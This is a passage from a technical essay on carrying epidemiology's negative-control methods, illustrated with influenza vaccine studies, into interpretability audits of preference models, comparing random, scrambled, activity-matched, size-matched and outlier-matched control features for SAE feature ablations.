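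Jackson and colleagues looked for this in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), a study of 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. In the influenza season, the risk ratio for hospitalisation with pneumonia or influenza was 0.82, meaning that vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk than unvaccinated people. The study also counted injuries. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, give the risk ratio for those as 0.83. A flu vaccine does not protect against accidents, so something else must explain the difference in injuries, and it could explain the difference in pneumonia as well. (The review dates its 0.82 to the period after the influenza season. The original abstract gives 0.82 for the season itself and 0.95 for the period after it.)

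Jackson and colleagues also looked at the months before each season, when there is little influenza for a vaccine to prevent. The risk ratio for hospitalisation was 0.72, lower than during the season. The ratio for death from any cause was 0.39 before the season, 0.56 during it and 0.74 afterwards, so the vaccine's apparent benefit was greatest before the season began. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records moved the ratios further from 1. The researchers concluded that the bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during the season.

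This doesn't show that the vaccine does nothing. If the bias had stayed the same into the season, dividing 0.56 by 0.39 would isolate the vaccine's own effect on deaths. The result is 1.44, which would mean that vaccination raised the risk of death by 44%. It is far more plausible that the bias faded over the months, which would also fit the ratios after the season. The control is therefore good evidence that a bias exists, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the bias is at another time.

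Negative controls can also show no effect, as hoped. *Effect of Influenza Vaccination on Hospitalizations*, a later study of Kaiser Permanente health plan members aged 50 and over, again found a lower risk among vaccinated people before the season began. The difference grew when influenza arrived, and the study estimated that the vaccine was 8.5% effective against hospitalisation for pneumonia and influenza in people aged 65 and over. It found no significant effect on injuries or heart disease. This estimate is modest but easier to believe than the 18% above.

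### Control exposures and control outcomes

Epidemiologists call the treatment or habit under study the exposure. Hospitalisation for injury is a negative control outcome, a variable that the exposure does not affect. A negative control exposure is a variable that does not affect the outcome under study. Shi and colleagues' example for the influenza study is a history of annual check-ups. Check-ups do not prevent influenza, but people who go for them tend to look after their health. If people with more check-ups had fewer hospitalisations for influenza than others with the same vaccination status, that would point to the same confounder as the injuries.

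Studies of smoking in pregnancy have used the father's smoking as the control exposure. If smoking mothers have lighter babies, the cause may be the smoke or something else about the household, such as income. A father's smoking is associated with the same household circumstances, but little of his smoke should reach the womb. To check this, researchers measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in non-smoking pregnant women whose partners smoked, and found low levels.

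Negative controls can use time or distance to make an effect practically impossible. Researchers studying air pollution and asthma used future pollution and pollution in a distant city as control exposures. Others studying whether examining the lower colon prevents cancer deaths used deaths from tumours further up the colon, beyond the instrument's reach, as the control outcome.

### The two conditions

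A negative control must meet two conditions. The no-effect condition is that the exposure has no causal effect on the control outcome, or that the control exposure has no causal effect on the outcome. The shared-bias condition is that the control is subject to the same distortions as the comparison of interest. Salt water in the biologist's experiment meets both conditions because it contains no enzyme but passes through the same pipettes and dishes.

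Shi and colleagues write the exposure as A, the outcome as Y, the control exposure as Z and the control outcome as W. X stands for the confounders that researchers have measured and U for those they have not. Y(a, z) is the value that Y would take if someone set A to a and Z to z. The no-effect condition, which epidemiologists call the exclusion restriction, is then

Y(a, z) = Y(a) and W(a, z) = W

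In words, changing Z would not change Y, and changing A or Z would not change W. The review also assumes that U and X account for every other link between the variables:

Z ⊥ (Y(a), W) | U, X

W ⊥ A | U, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same values of". The second line means that, among people who are equally careful about their health and alike on everything in X, vaccinated and unvaccinated people are injured equally often.

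For confounding, the shared-bias condition is called U-comparability:

W is not independent of U, given X

Z is not independent of U, given A and X

The last line includes A because people may get their flu shot at a check-up. People with more check-ups would then have less influenza because of the vaccine. Comparing only people with the same vaccination status removes this effect.

The no-effect condition is easy to break by accident. Shi and colleagues list the case in which the outcome causes the control outcome. If influenza weakened some older people so much that they fell, an effective vaccine would prevent some injuries, and the injury control would fail even in a study with no confounding. Hospitalisations before the season don't have this problem.

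The formula for U-comparability is also weaker than the idea behind it. Shi and colleagues explain that the control must have the same unmeasured confounders as the main comparison, but the formula requires only that the control depend on U. Suppose U includes both careful habits and frailty, and injuries depend only on habits. Injuries then satisfy the formula but cannot reveal confounding by frailty.

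The data alone cannot establish either condition. Researchers have to argue for both from what they know about the subject.

### Interpreting a control that fails or passes

An effect in a negative control suggests that the study is biased, but it does not identify confounding as the cause. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that measurement error, missing data or the way people entered the study can produce the same result. The control may also fail because someone wrongly assumed that it had no effect. Even if the study is biased, the bias in the main comparison may be too small to matter.

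A control that shows nothing is harder to interpret. It would be reassuring if the control were sure to pick up any bias in the main comparison, and a simple linear model from Shi and colleagues' review shows why it may not. If researchers compare the outcomes of people with and without the exposure, they find

difference in Y = β(YA) + β(YU) × β(UA)

difference in W = β(WU) × β(UA)

Here β(YA) is the true effect, β(UA) is how much the confounder differs with the exposure, and β(YU) and β(WU) are how strongly the confounder affects the two outcomes. In an invented example, the true effect is 0, β(UA) is 0.8, β(YU) is 0.5 and β(WU) is 0.05. The main comparison shows a spurious effect of 0.4, while the control shows 0.04. A study that can detect only differences above 0.1 would pass the control and report the 0.4 as real. A larger sample would eventually reveal the 0.04, but researchers might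 dismiss such a small bias. If β(WU) were 0, the control could not reveal the confounding at any sample size.

Two confounders may also cancel out in the control outcome but push the main outcome in the same direction, so the control shows no effect even though both bias the main comparison. The control may also share only some of the main comparison's sources of bias, as injuries do when frailty is a confounder.

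Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that shrink effects. If medical records often misstate who had the vaccine, a real benefit of the vaccine will look smaller than it is. But an effect of zero stays zero however bad the records are, so the control passes. Bots and colleagues suggest that positive controls, where researchers know a real effect exists, are better at detecting such errors.

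Shi and colleagues cite work on control exposures that share the bias but may also affect the outcome themselves. If such a control shows no association with the outcome after adjustment for the main exposure, that null result is still evidence against confounding, because the bias and the control's own effect must either both be absent or cancel exactly.

Few researchers explain why their negative controls should share the bias of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues report a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were trying to address. Only 4.3%, or about eight papers, gave reasons for assuming that the control shared the main comparison's bias. Without those reasons, a reader cannot tell whether a null result suggests that the main comparison is unbiased or only that the control does not share its bias.

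The guidance that Bots and colleagues offer is mostly about decisions to make before seeing any results. Researchers should name the bias they expect and its direction, list variables that meet the no-effect condition, and check which of them share the bias. They should decide how much overlap is enough and how small an effect counts as null. They then repeat the main analysis with the control swapped in. If they plan to use several controls, they can rank them in advance by how well each meets the conditions. Averaging the results is risky, since one control with a positive bias and another with a negative bias can average to zero. (A separate approach uses dozens of controls to estimate how large errors usually are, and it does not ask whether each one shares the bias.)

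This advice is easy to apply to preference models. Before computing anything, an auditor could write down, "I expect attribution to favour features that are active on many tokens, and a control within 0.1 points of zero counts as null." The auditor would then run the control with the same response pairs, attribution method and replacement value for removed features as in the main analysis.

### Exposure, outcome and confounder in a preference model

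How the epidemiologists' terms apply to a preference model depends on the kind of evidence. An auditor may test for an association by checking across many pairs whether a candidate feature is more active in the response with the higher reward, or may remove the feature and measure the effect. The two right-hand columns below are a proposal, and no published study appears to have applied the whole scheme to a preference model.

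| Term | Influenza study | Association across pairs | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (A) | Getting vaccinated | How much more active the candidate feature is in response A than in response B | Removing the candidate feature |
| Outcome (Y) | Hospitalisation for influenza | The reward gap | The change in the reward gap |
| Confounder (U) | Care for one's health | A property of the responses, such as length, that changes both the feature's activity and the gap | No direct counterpart. The main danger is damage that removing almost any large feature would do |
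| Control exposure (Z) | Annual check-ups | The difference in activity of a control feature that also rises with length but does not affect the reward | Removing a control feature that is similarly active on the same tokens |
| Control outcome (W) | Hospitalisation for injury | The gap that a separate preference model gives the same pair | The change in an output that the damage would alter but the candidate should not |

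The separate preference model in the third column is the counterpart of tumours beyond the instrument's reach. A feature inside one model cannot affect another model's score. If the feature's activity predicts the second model's gap as well as it predicts the first's, the association can arise from the text alone.

"Confounder" has another use in research on reward models. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies an SAE to a process reward model, which scores steps of reasoning, and picks out features whose average activity differs between two classes of examples. It calls these confounding features and adjusts for them to estimate the effect of a reasoning path on the reward. The exposure in that paper is the reasoning path, whereas in the table it is a feature, and the confounder is something else about the response.

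The label is also debatable. A reward model computes its features from the text it reads, so a feature stands between the text and the score. Epidemiologists call a variable in that position a mediator, a step through which the exposure has its effect. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of that effect. A developer may want this if the model rewards a trick, but an auditor can't assume that the usual theory of confounding applies unchanged.

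### Association across pairs

Suppose a preference model adds 0.5 points for every 100 extra words and ignores a candidate feature that tracks step-by-step explanations. Explanations take space, so responses in which the feature is more active run 80 words longer on average. The reward gap in favour of those responses is then 0.4 points on average, and a ranking by association would credit the feature with a preference for explanations. (These numbers repeat the linear example above, with length as the confounder and a true effect of zero.)

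A control feature that has no influence on the reward but also fires more in long responses would be associated with the gap too, which would warn the auditor. A control feature unrelated to length, such as one for place names, would show no association and falsely reassure the auditor. As with the check-ups, the auditor should compare pairs in which the candidate differs by the same amount. Otherwise, a control that often fires together with the candidate could be associated with the gap only because the candidate has a real effect.

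Most of the selection methods described earlier rank features by some form of association. Guo, Li and Chen showed in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that such rankings can predict the effect of removing a feature very badly. They tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all ordinary language models. In one example, Gemma gave the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a statistical importance method ranked first hardly changed this, although it was by far the larger of the two edits they tried. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results are consistent with it. They fitted a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's activity, and used it to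 predict whether removing the feature would raise or lower the output. The prediction was right in 17 to 35% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from gradients, which attribution patching uses, were right in 91 to 97%.

The probes predicted the sign correctly less than half the time, which is worse than coin flips, probably in large part because they read only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was active earlier but inactive at that token, the probe predicted that removing it would change nothing, and a prediction of no change cannot have the right sign. An auditor who reads features only at the last token, where the reward head sits, could make the same mistake.

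Guo and colleagues also prove more generally that if removing a feature moves a model's activations in a direction in which they don't vary across a sample of texts, no statistic computed from those texts can determine even the sign of the effect. The texts show how the model's output varies only along the directions in which its activations vary, so two models could agree on every text in the sample but respond in opposite ways to the removal. The proof allows for a wide class of possible models. If the auditor has access to the model's internals, gradients and ablations supply the missing information.

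### Ablation is an experiment

Ablation removes the usual worry about confounding. Long responses may contain more of the candidate feature, but length doesn't affect whether the feature is removed, because the auditor decides that. The auditor can also score the same response with and without the feature, changing nothing else about it, so each response serves as its own comparison. Epidemiologists can't do this with a vaccine, because they never see the same person's outcome both with and without it.

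However, the auditor also changes things unrelated to the feature's meaning. Removing a large component gives the later layers an input unlike those they were trained on, and changes the normalisation factor, which rescales everything else. Zeroing a few massive activations severely damaged LLaMA2-7B's performance, but this is little reason to think the model stored its knowledge in them. So the measured effect of such a removal is real but not specific to what the feature represents.

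*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, makes the same distinction. It treats an intervention as causal in the sense that it changes the output, but says that a successful intervention does not necessarily validate an interpretation of how the unmodified model works. Suppose that removing a feature labelled "admits uncertainty" widens a reward gap. The wider gap alone does not show whether the model penalises admissions of uncertainty or whether the removal enlarged every difference between the two responses by shrinking the activations.

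*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies both kinds of control to this problem, in Pythia, a family of small language models. The first step was association. The researchers labelled each SAE feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired, and accepted the label if the token was more than four times as frequent as usual. They tried 16 features that should fail, including random directions, scrambled features and features that almost never fire, and all 16 did. They then removed strongly associated features and measured how much worse the model became at predicting, in two places:

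S = (increase in loss on the labelled token − increase in loss elsewhere) / standard error

A feature had support if S was above 1.96 and the loss on its own token went up. The loss elsewhere is a control outcome, because general damage would raise it too. As a control exposure, the researchers also removed a second feature for each candidate, matched to it for activity and tested on the same token.

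Ablation supported 45% of the 405 candidates, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The share of candidates supported ranged from 24% to 58% across layers. About 2.5% of ineffective features would score above 1.96 by chance, so the rate among controls was no higher than expected. The result supports using the labelling method as a source of ideas, but not treating its labels as established, because more than half of the strongly associated features had no support from ablation. Some of those may have real effects that the test was too weak to detect.

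The 16 easy controls in the first step show why the shared-bias condition matters. There is no reason to expect a random direction to fire on one particular token, so rejecting it is little evidence about features that do. The paper describes these controls as limited. The activity-matched features were a much harder comparison, and the 45% is meaningful because of that comparison.

None of this comes from preference models. In a preference model, the loss on the labelled token would correspond to the reward gap on pairs that differ in the behaviour the label describes. The loss on other tokens would correspond to the reward gap on pairs that do not differ in that behaviour.

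### Coffee, decaf and the right comparison

The meaning of an ablation result depends on the comparison. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with no drink measures the effect of everything in the cup, including the water. Comparing it with water leaves out the effect of the fluid, and comparing it with caffeinated water also leaves out the effect of the caffeine. Comparing it with decaffeinated coffee measures the effect of the caffeine alone.

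When an auditor compares a preference model with and without a candidate feature, the difference includes both the effect of losing that feature and the effect of losing any component of that size. To estimate the second effect, the auditor can remove a control feature of similar size and activity from the same response. The control feature serves the same purpose as decaf in a caffeine study, which helps separate the effect of caffeine from the other effects of drinking coffee.

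Hunter and colleagues sort experimental controls by whether researchers expect an effect (non-null) or not (null), and by what the expectation is about. A treatment-control is a different treatment with a known result for the main outcome. An outcome-control is a different outcome with a known result under the main treatment. A contrast-control is a difference, known in advance, between two treatments. In the table, Y is the change in the main outcome, Y′ the change in another outcome, and τ a difference between two treatments. The last column is a proposal that treats the change in the reward gap as the main outcome.

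| Control | Expectation | Coffee experiment | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null treatment | Y = 0 | Sitting quietly does not change blood pressure | Running the ablation code without removing anything does not change the gap |
| Non-null treatment | Y ≠ 0 | A drug known to raise blood pressure does so | Removing everything along the reward head's weights, just before the head, makes the gap zero |
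| Null outcome | Y′ = 0 | Coffee does not change flexibility | Removing the candidate does not change the score of a response on which it is inactive |
| Non-null outcome | Y′ ≠ 0 | Coffee changes electrolyte levels | Removing the candidate lowers its own activity when the auditor measures it again |
| Null contrast | τ = 0 | Coffee and decaf have the same short-term effect on body weight | Removing a control feature has the same effect on the gap as removing nothing |
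| Non-null contrast | τ ≠ 0 | Coffee and decaf have different effects on reaction time | Removing features already known to respond to formatting changes the gap between a formatted answer and a plain one |

Hunter and colleagues classify negative control exposures and negative control outcomes as null contrast-controls. The other types mostly check that the experiment works as intended. The control in the first row would reveal the kind of shift that *SteerRM* measured when its SAE reconstruction kept every feature. An auditor using SAE reconstructions would need to know how much of that shift remains in the reward gap before crediting any feature.

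The second row is useful because the correct result is known exactly. The head uses only the part of the final activations that lies along its weights, so removing that part must give both responses the same reward and reduce the gap to zero. If the gap is not zero, the code is removing the wrong thing or removing it in the wrong place. The third row is a weaker check because, with an inactive feature, the control can fail only through a software error or a reconstruction that changes the activations anyway.

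In people, a contrast is harder to measure than a single outcome. Nobody can drink coffee and decaf at the same moment, so researchers have to estimate the difference from groups. An auditor can run every version of a preference model on the same response, so the distinction between treatment-controls and contrast-controls matters less for these models. The auditor still doesn't know whether the result holds for other pairs.

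Editing the text instead of the activations brings back some confounding. Hunter and colleagues describe a survey experiment on whether people would support military force against an imaginary country. Telling respondents that the country was a democracy also led them to assume that it was richer and probably in Europe. Researchers studying this problem asked about those assumptions directly and used the answers as controls to choose a better design. Similarly, adding "I don't know" to a response can also change its length and punctuation, and a preference model may react to any of these changes.

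Hunter and colleagues recommend trying out controls in a pilot study, because a control can reveal a flaw but cannot repair the experiment afterwards. A pilot on a few dozen pairs takes an auditor little effort. If removing a supposed control feature changes the gap in the pilot, the ablation method may be at fault, or the feature may really influence the preference, contrary to the auditor's assumption.

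## Which features can serve as controls?

Few real features fully meet both the no-effect condition and the shared-bias condition. A control that more closely resembles the candidate can rule out more rival explanations, but it is also more likely to have its own effect on the reward.

The table lists controls roughly from weakest to most demanding. All the experiments in this section use language models or other kinds of networks, not preference models. The last two rows are proposals.

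| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Any change to the activations would move the gap | Whether a change as large as the candidate's would |
| Random direction, scaled to the candidate's size | Any change this large would | Whether a change along directions the model uses would |
| Scrambled feature | Any direction with the same mix of entries would | Whether an overlap with outlier dimensions matters |
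| Random active feature | Removing any learned feature that is active here would | Whether the candidate's size or firing rate matters |
| Feature matched on firing rate | Removing anything active this often would | Whether size matters |
| Feature matched on activation size or removed length | Removing anything this large would | Whether firing rate or outliers matter |
| Feature matched on outlier overlap | Removing anything that carries the outlier would | Whether the outlier itself carries the preference |
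| Direction orthogonal to the reward head | Rescaling by the final normalisation would | Everything that happens in earlier layers |

### Random directions

The simplest control is a direction u that the auditor draws at random and scales to length 1. Removing it means subtracting the part of the activations h that lies along it:

h without u = h − (h · u) u

If this changes the reward gap as much as ablating the candidate does, the candidate is nothing special.

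*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this control on a language model with 80 layers. In two sets of 50 test items, the behaviour under study appeared 21 and 23 times without any edit, and 19 and 23 times with a random direction removed at every layer. The removal still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 completions, so it affected the model but not the behaviour. An auditor can make the same check by looking at the two rewards separately. An unchanged gap is informative if the control moved both rewards, but if it moved neither, the control may be too weak.

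A random direction may also remove much less from the activations than the candidate does. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) corrected for this in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, by rescaling 20 random directions so that each removed a vector of the same length from every token's activations as the direction under study did. That direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, while the random ones averaged −1.9, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none came near 15.2.

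Some researchers also require the random direction to be perpendicular to the candidate. This makes little difference, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to each other. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), the cosine between random directions and the candidates never exceeded 0.06 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested random changes with and without this requirement on 72 altered prompts that a model got wrong. Moving the activations halfway back to those of the original prompt fixed 51.4% of the failures. Random changes of the same length fixed 2.8%, and random changes perpendicular to the correction fixed 1.6%.

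Contrasts this large are common when random directions are the controls, so they are not very impressive. They rule out the idea that any change of the same size would have the same effect, which few people would have believed.

### Why random directions suit always-active candidates badly

In d dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/√d of the activation's length, or 1/64 for d = 4,096. Ablating a candidate feature that carries the spike of about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B removes nearly all of the spike, while ablating a random direction removes about 41. The random direction therefore controls for a change 64 times smaller than the one the auditor made.

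Scaling the control up to match the size of the candidate edit creates another problem. The activation's component along the random direction is only 41, so subtracting 2,600 creates a new outlier of about −2,560 and leaves the spike in place. The activation becomes 1.4 times as long, whereas removing the spike makes it far shorter. The next normalisation step therefore shrinks everything else in the control run and enlarges everything else in the candidate run.

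A milder form of the same problem affects any always-active feature that makes up a large share of the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a vision model in which a single component carries 96% of the variance, while a random direction carries 1/d on average, where d is the number of activation dimensions. Routing a random direction around the SAE, so that the SAE no longer had to reconstruct it, left the unexplained variance at 1.31%. Routing the main component around the SAE lowered it to 1.27%, a small change but several times the variation between training runs.

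### Scrambled features

Scrambling keeps more of the candidate. The auditor shuffles the 4,096 entries of the candidate's direction, which preserves the direction's length and values but changes their order.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that 16 easy controls, including scrambled copies of SAE features, failed its labelling test. In each of four layers, the researchers made a scrambled copy and a noisy copy of the SAE feature most strongly associated with a token. When a control fired, the token most associated with it was at most 1.2 times as frequent as usual, compared with 137 to 187 times for the original features. Even the noisy copies, which should have been the hardest to reject, had lost nearly all of the association. In an earlier run with a different definition of the label, one noisy copy passed.

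Scrambling is especially unsuitable for a candidate that overlaps with an outlier dimension. It moves the candidate's largest entry to another coordinate, where the model probably has no outlier, so there is much less to remove.

Another option is to use real features and make only the claim about them false. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether a feature in one SAE can stand in for its counterpart in another SAE of the same model. One of its controls pairs each feature with a different feature's counterpart, so both features are real and only the match is wrong. This is closer to what an auditor of a preference model needs, because the usual worry is that a real feature gets credit for something it doesn't do.

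### Random active features

Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a control has to be active on the responses under study. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, drew such controls at random. They looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters. After screening out features tied to the question's format, they edited each remaining feature individually and measured the change in the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. For comparison, they made the same edits to random features on the questions where those features were most active.

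When the edits covered the text of the question or the answer options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved it by 0.154 and the random ones by 0.237. Without the random features for comparison, 0.154 would look like a real effect. This matters for auditing preference models because the reward head also reads the last token.

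Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not match the random features on firing rate or edit size. When they adjusted for edit size and context afterwards, the selected features kept a clear advantage only for edits to the answer options.

The same study also shows that sparse features can be misleading controls for dense ones. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, and the features it chose moved the last-token margin by 1.76, more than seven times as much as random features did. But the HalluSAE features had a median firing rate of 58%, compared with about 0.13% for the random features, and this difference could explain the whole difference in effect. Of the features that the HalluSAE classifier used, 95.5% also failed the screening for format and similar artefacts, and editing HalluSAE features did not correct significantly more wrong answers.

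### Matching on size

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested several rival explanations with separate controls. They studied features that are active both when a language model answers a question directly and when it writes out its reasoning first. Removing these shared features at the answer position lowered the probability of the model's answer, sometimes by more than 0.9.

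Removing that many active features might always have this effect, so Wang and colleagues removed the same number of random features that were active in only one of the two runs, and then the same number from the direct run alone. The total size of the removal might also matter, so they added unshared features from the direct run in random order until the combined vector was as long as the original one, within a set tolerance.

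On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, removing the shared features from Qwen3-8B lowered the answer probability by 0.94, and removing the norm-matched control lowered it by 0.14. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was 0.36 for the shared features and 0.17 for the control, and on two other datasets the control's effect was also 40 to 50% of the shared features' effect. The control effects for Llama-3.1-8B are therefore too large to call close to zero, as the paper does for all its control effects.

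Wang and colleagues also removed the same number of features chosen only for having the largest activations. In Qwen3-8B this lowered the answer probability by 0.935, almost the same drop as from removing the shared features. The shared features may therefore be mostly those with the largest activations. If so, the norm-matched control would have to combine many small features to reach the same norm, so it would match the total but not how it is distributed across features. An auditor testing a single large feature should look for a single control feature of similar size.

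The result can also depend on how the researcher measures the size of an intervention. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studied a model of brain recordings, comparing a filter that removes the alpha rhythm with a sham filter. At full strength, the alpha filter's effect on how often SAE features fired was 7.33 times the sham filter's, averaged over 27 configurations. After the researchers matched the filters on how much they distorted the signal over time, the ratio fell to 1.42. Dividing the original effects by distortion over time gave a ratio of 1.32, but dividing them by the energy removed from the frequency spectrum gave 0.28, which reverses the conclusion. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results. For a feature ablation, the natural choice is the length of the vector that the ablation subtracts.

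### The single-token study

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used matched controls on a much larger scale. A single-token feature fires on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Removing the feature should lower the model's raw score, or logit, for that word, so the expected effect is clear in advance.

For each single-token feature, Cho and colleagues drew five other features from the same SAE whose average activity, when active, was within a factor of two of that feature's. They removed each control at the same positions and measured the effect on the same word. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls. In the two Gemma-2-2B combinations, Cho and colleagues also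 split the features by activity, and the result held even for the least active quarter.

The controls had almost no effect, with medians from 0 to −0.0012 logits across the seven combinations. The single-token features also had small median effects, between −0.002 and −0.027 in six combinations and −0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B. A control with the right average activity can still be inactive on the tokens where the single-token feature fires, in which case removing it there changes nothing. An auditor should match activity on those tokens.

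Cho and colleagues had found the single-token features for their causal experiments by comparing each feature's direction with the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. A feature might lower the logit just because its direction resembles that embedding, so they then looked for stricter controls, whose cosine with the embedding was within 0.02 of the single-token feature's. A typical single-token feature had at most two such controls among about 16,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, and none in the four Llama layers they examined.

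They instead used the five nearest features as controls, with a median mismatch of 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. In layer 1 of Llama, removing these controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features. Removing the controls therefore had more than two thirds as large an effect, even though they were poorly matched. Removing the single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. But only a control that shared the property used to select the features showed how much of the effect might come from that property.

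### Matching on firing rate

Firing rate is the obvious variable to match for an always-active candidate. Zhang and Wang (2026) matched on it in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* to study how interpretable dominant features are, meaning those accounting for the largest share of an SAE's total activity. A language model read a description of each feature and tried to rank three texts by how strongly the feature responded to them. It did slightly worse for dominant features. Since dominant features also tend to fire more often, Zhang and Wang paired each one with a less dominant feature of similar firing rate from the same SAE.

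They ranked the features by firing rate and set a caliper, the largest difference in rank they would accept. A caliper of 0.05 allows a difference of five percentile points. The table shows what happened as they loosened the caliper. The standardised difference is the gap between the two groups' average firing rates, divided by the standard deviation. Epidemiologists often treat values below 0.1 as acceptable.

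| Caliper | Dominant features with a match | Standardised difference in firing rate | Difference in ranking accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |

The deficit remained at every setting, so firing rate does not explain it. But at the strictest caliper, almost half of the dominant features had no match, and these are probably the ones that fire most often, which are the features an auditor worries about. Zhang and Wang also note that matching on firing rate does not rule out differences in grammar, position or meaning.

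*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* matched each of its 405 candidates with up to three control features from the same layer that had a different label but a similar firing rate and activity. Ablation supported 0.45 of the candidates but only 0.005 of the controls.

In a first run, with one control per feature matched only on firing rate, the figures were 0.46 and 0.07. The drop from 0.07 to 0.005 may not be due to better matching alone, because the researchers changed several other things between the runs, including the ablation method and the label definition. They also began using a majority vote among the three controls. Counting only the first control gives 0.02.

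The 0.45 also excludes 191 of the 600 selected features because their tokens were too rare in the test texts. Of those 191, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", a token that occurred in only one article. Counting all 191 as unsupported lowers the 0.45 to 0.31.

To check how well the test detects real effects, the researchers used a positive control. They ablated the direction along which the labelled token's logit rises fastest, which should harm the prediction of that token more than that of others. The test detected this effect in 79% and 100% of cases in two layers of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but in only 55% and 7% in two layers of a model with 410 million. In the worst layer, 93% of these ablations harmed the labelled token less than other tokens, so the positive control failed there and can't be used to judge the test's sensitivity. In the two layers where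 the positive control worked, ablation supported 40% of the candidates and none of the matched controls.

Switching features on supported more of them than ablation did. The researchers added each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether the prediction of the labelled token improved. This test supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Redundancy between features may explain the difference. But the researchers ran no matched controls for switching on, so it is unclear how many unrelated features would have passed. An auditor who adds features to a preference model needs a new set of controls for that test.

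### Matching on outlier overlap

None of these designs matches on overlap with outlier dimensions, though for many suspicious candidates this may be the variable that matters most. A simple measure is the share of a feature's squared length that lies in the outlier coordinates:

O = (sum of vⱼ² over the outlier coordinates j) / (sum of vⱼ² over all coordinates)

If a direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates and two of them are outliers, O is 0.05%. A feature that carries the spike might have an O of 80% or more.

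Matching on O can conflict with the rule that a control should not resemble the candidate. If two features each have 81% of their squared length in the same coordinate, the absolute value of their cosine is at least 0.62, whatever their other coordinates are. A similarity limit below that would reject every well-matched control. The auditor can avoid this by leaving the outlier coordinates out of the cosine.

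If the dictionary contains no such feature, the auditor can build a direction v′ by keeping the candidate's entries in the outlier coordinates and shuffling the rest. On every token t, the auditor subtracts f(t) v′, where f(t) is the candidate's activity. The control then acts on the same tokens as the candidate, with the same length and the same effect on the outlier. If the gap changes as much as it did for the candidate, the candidate's label does not explain the effect, though the outlier may still carry part of the preference.

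### Directions the reward head ignores

At the last layer, an auditor can build a control whose direct effect is exactly zero. The reward head ignores any direction at right angles to its weights w. To make one, the auditor takes a random direction or another feature's direction z and subtracts the part that lies along w:

u = z − (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

If the auditor removes u from the head's input after the final normalisation, neither reward can change, so any change means the code is wrong.

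Removing u before the normalisation can still change both rewards, because it changes the length of h. This makes u a control for rescaling. For each response, the auditor chooses the size of the edit along u so that h ends up the same length as it does after removing the candidate. The normalisation then has the same effect in both runs, and the remaining difference between them is the candidate's contribution along w. Here, w has to include the learned weights of the normalisation.

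Nourbakhsh and colleagues use a related quantity to choose features in language models. They multiply a feature's activity by its alignment with the difference between the output directions for the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer. A feature can predict errors well and still have almost no such alignment. The difference between output directions varies with the question, but a preference model uses the same w for every response, so the same control directions work for all pairs.

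The guarantee holds only at the last layer. In a middle layer, the auditor cannot assume that a direction orthogonal to w has no effect, because later layers can turn it into one that the head reads. Nadaf's swapping experiments in Skywork, where the first MLP block had the largest effect, suggest that this happens a lot.

### A matching procedure

The following procedure combines parts of these designs. No published study appears to have run it on a preference model.

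1. Choose the variables before measuring any effect on the reward. A reasonable set is the number of tokens on which the feature fires, the length that ablation subtracts from the activations, and the outlier overlap O. The auditor should measure the first two separately for responses A and B. If the candidate is mostly active in A and the control is equally active in both, the control's distortions will cancel in the gap and the candidate's will not. (Matching this closely can also match away a real cause, for instance if the model rewards length.)

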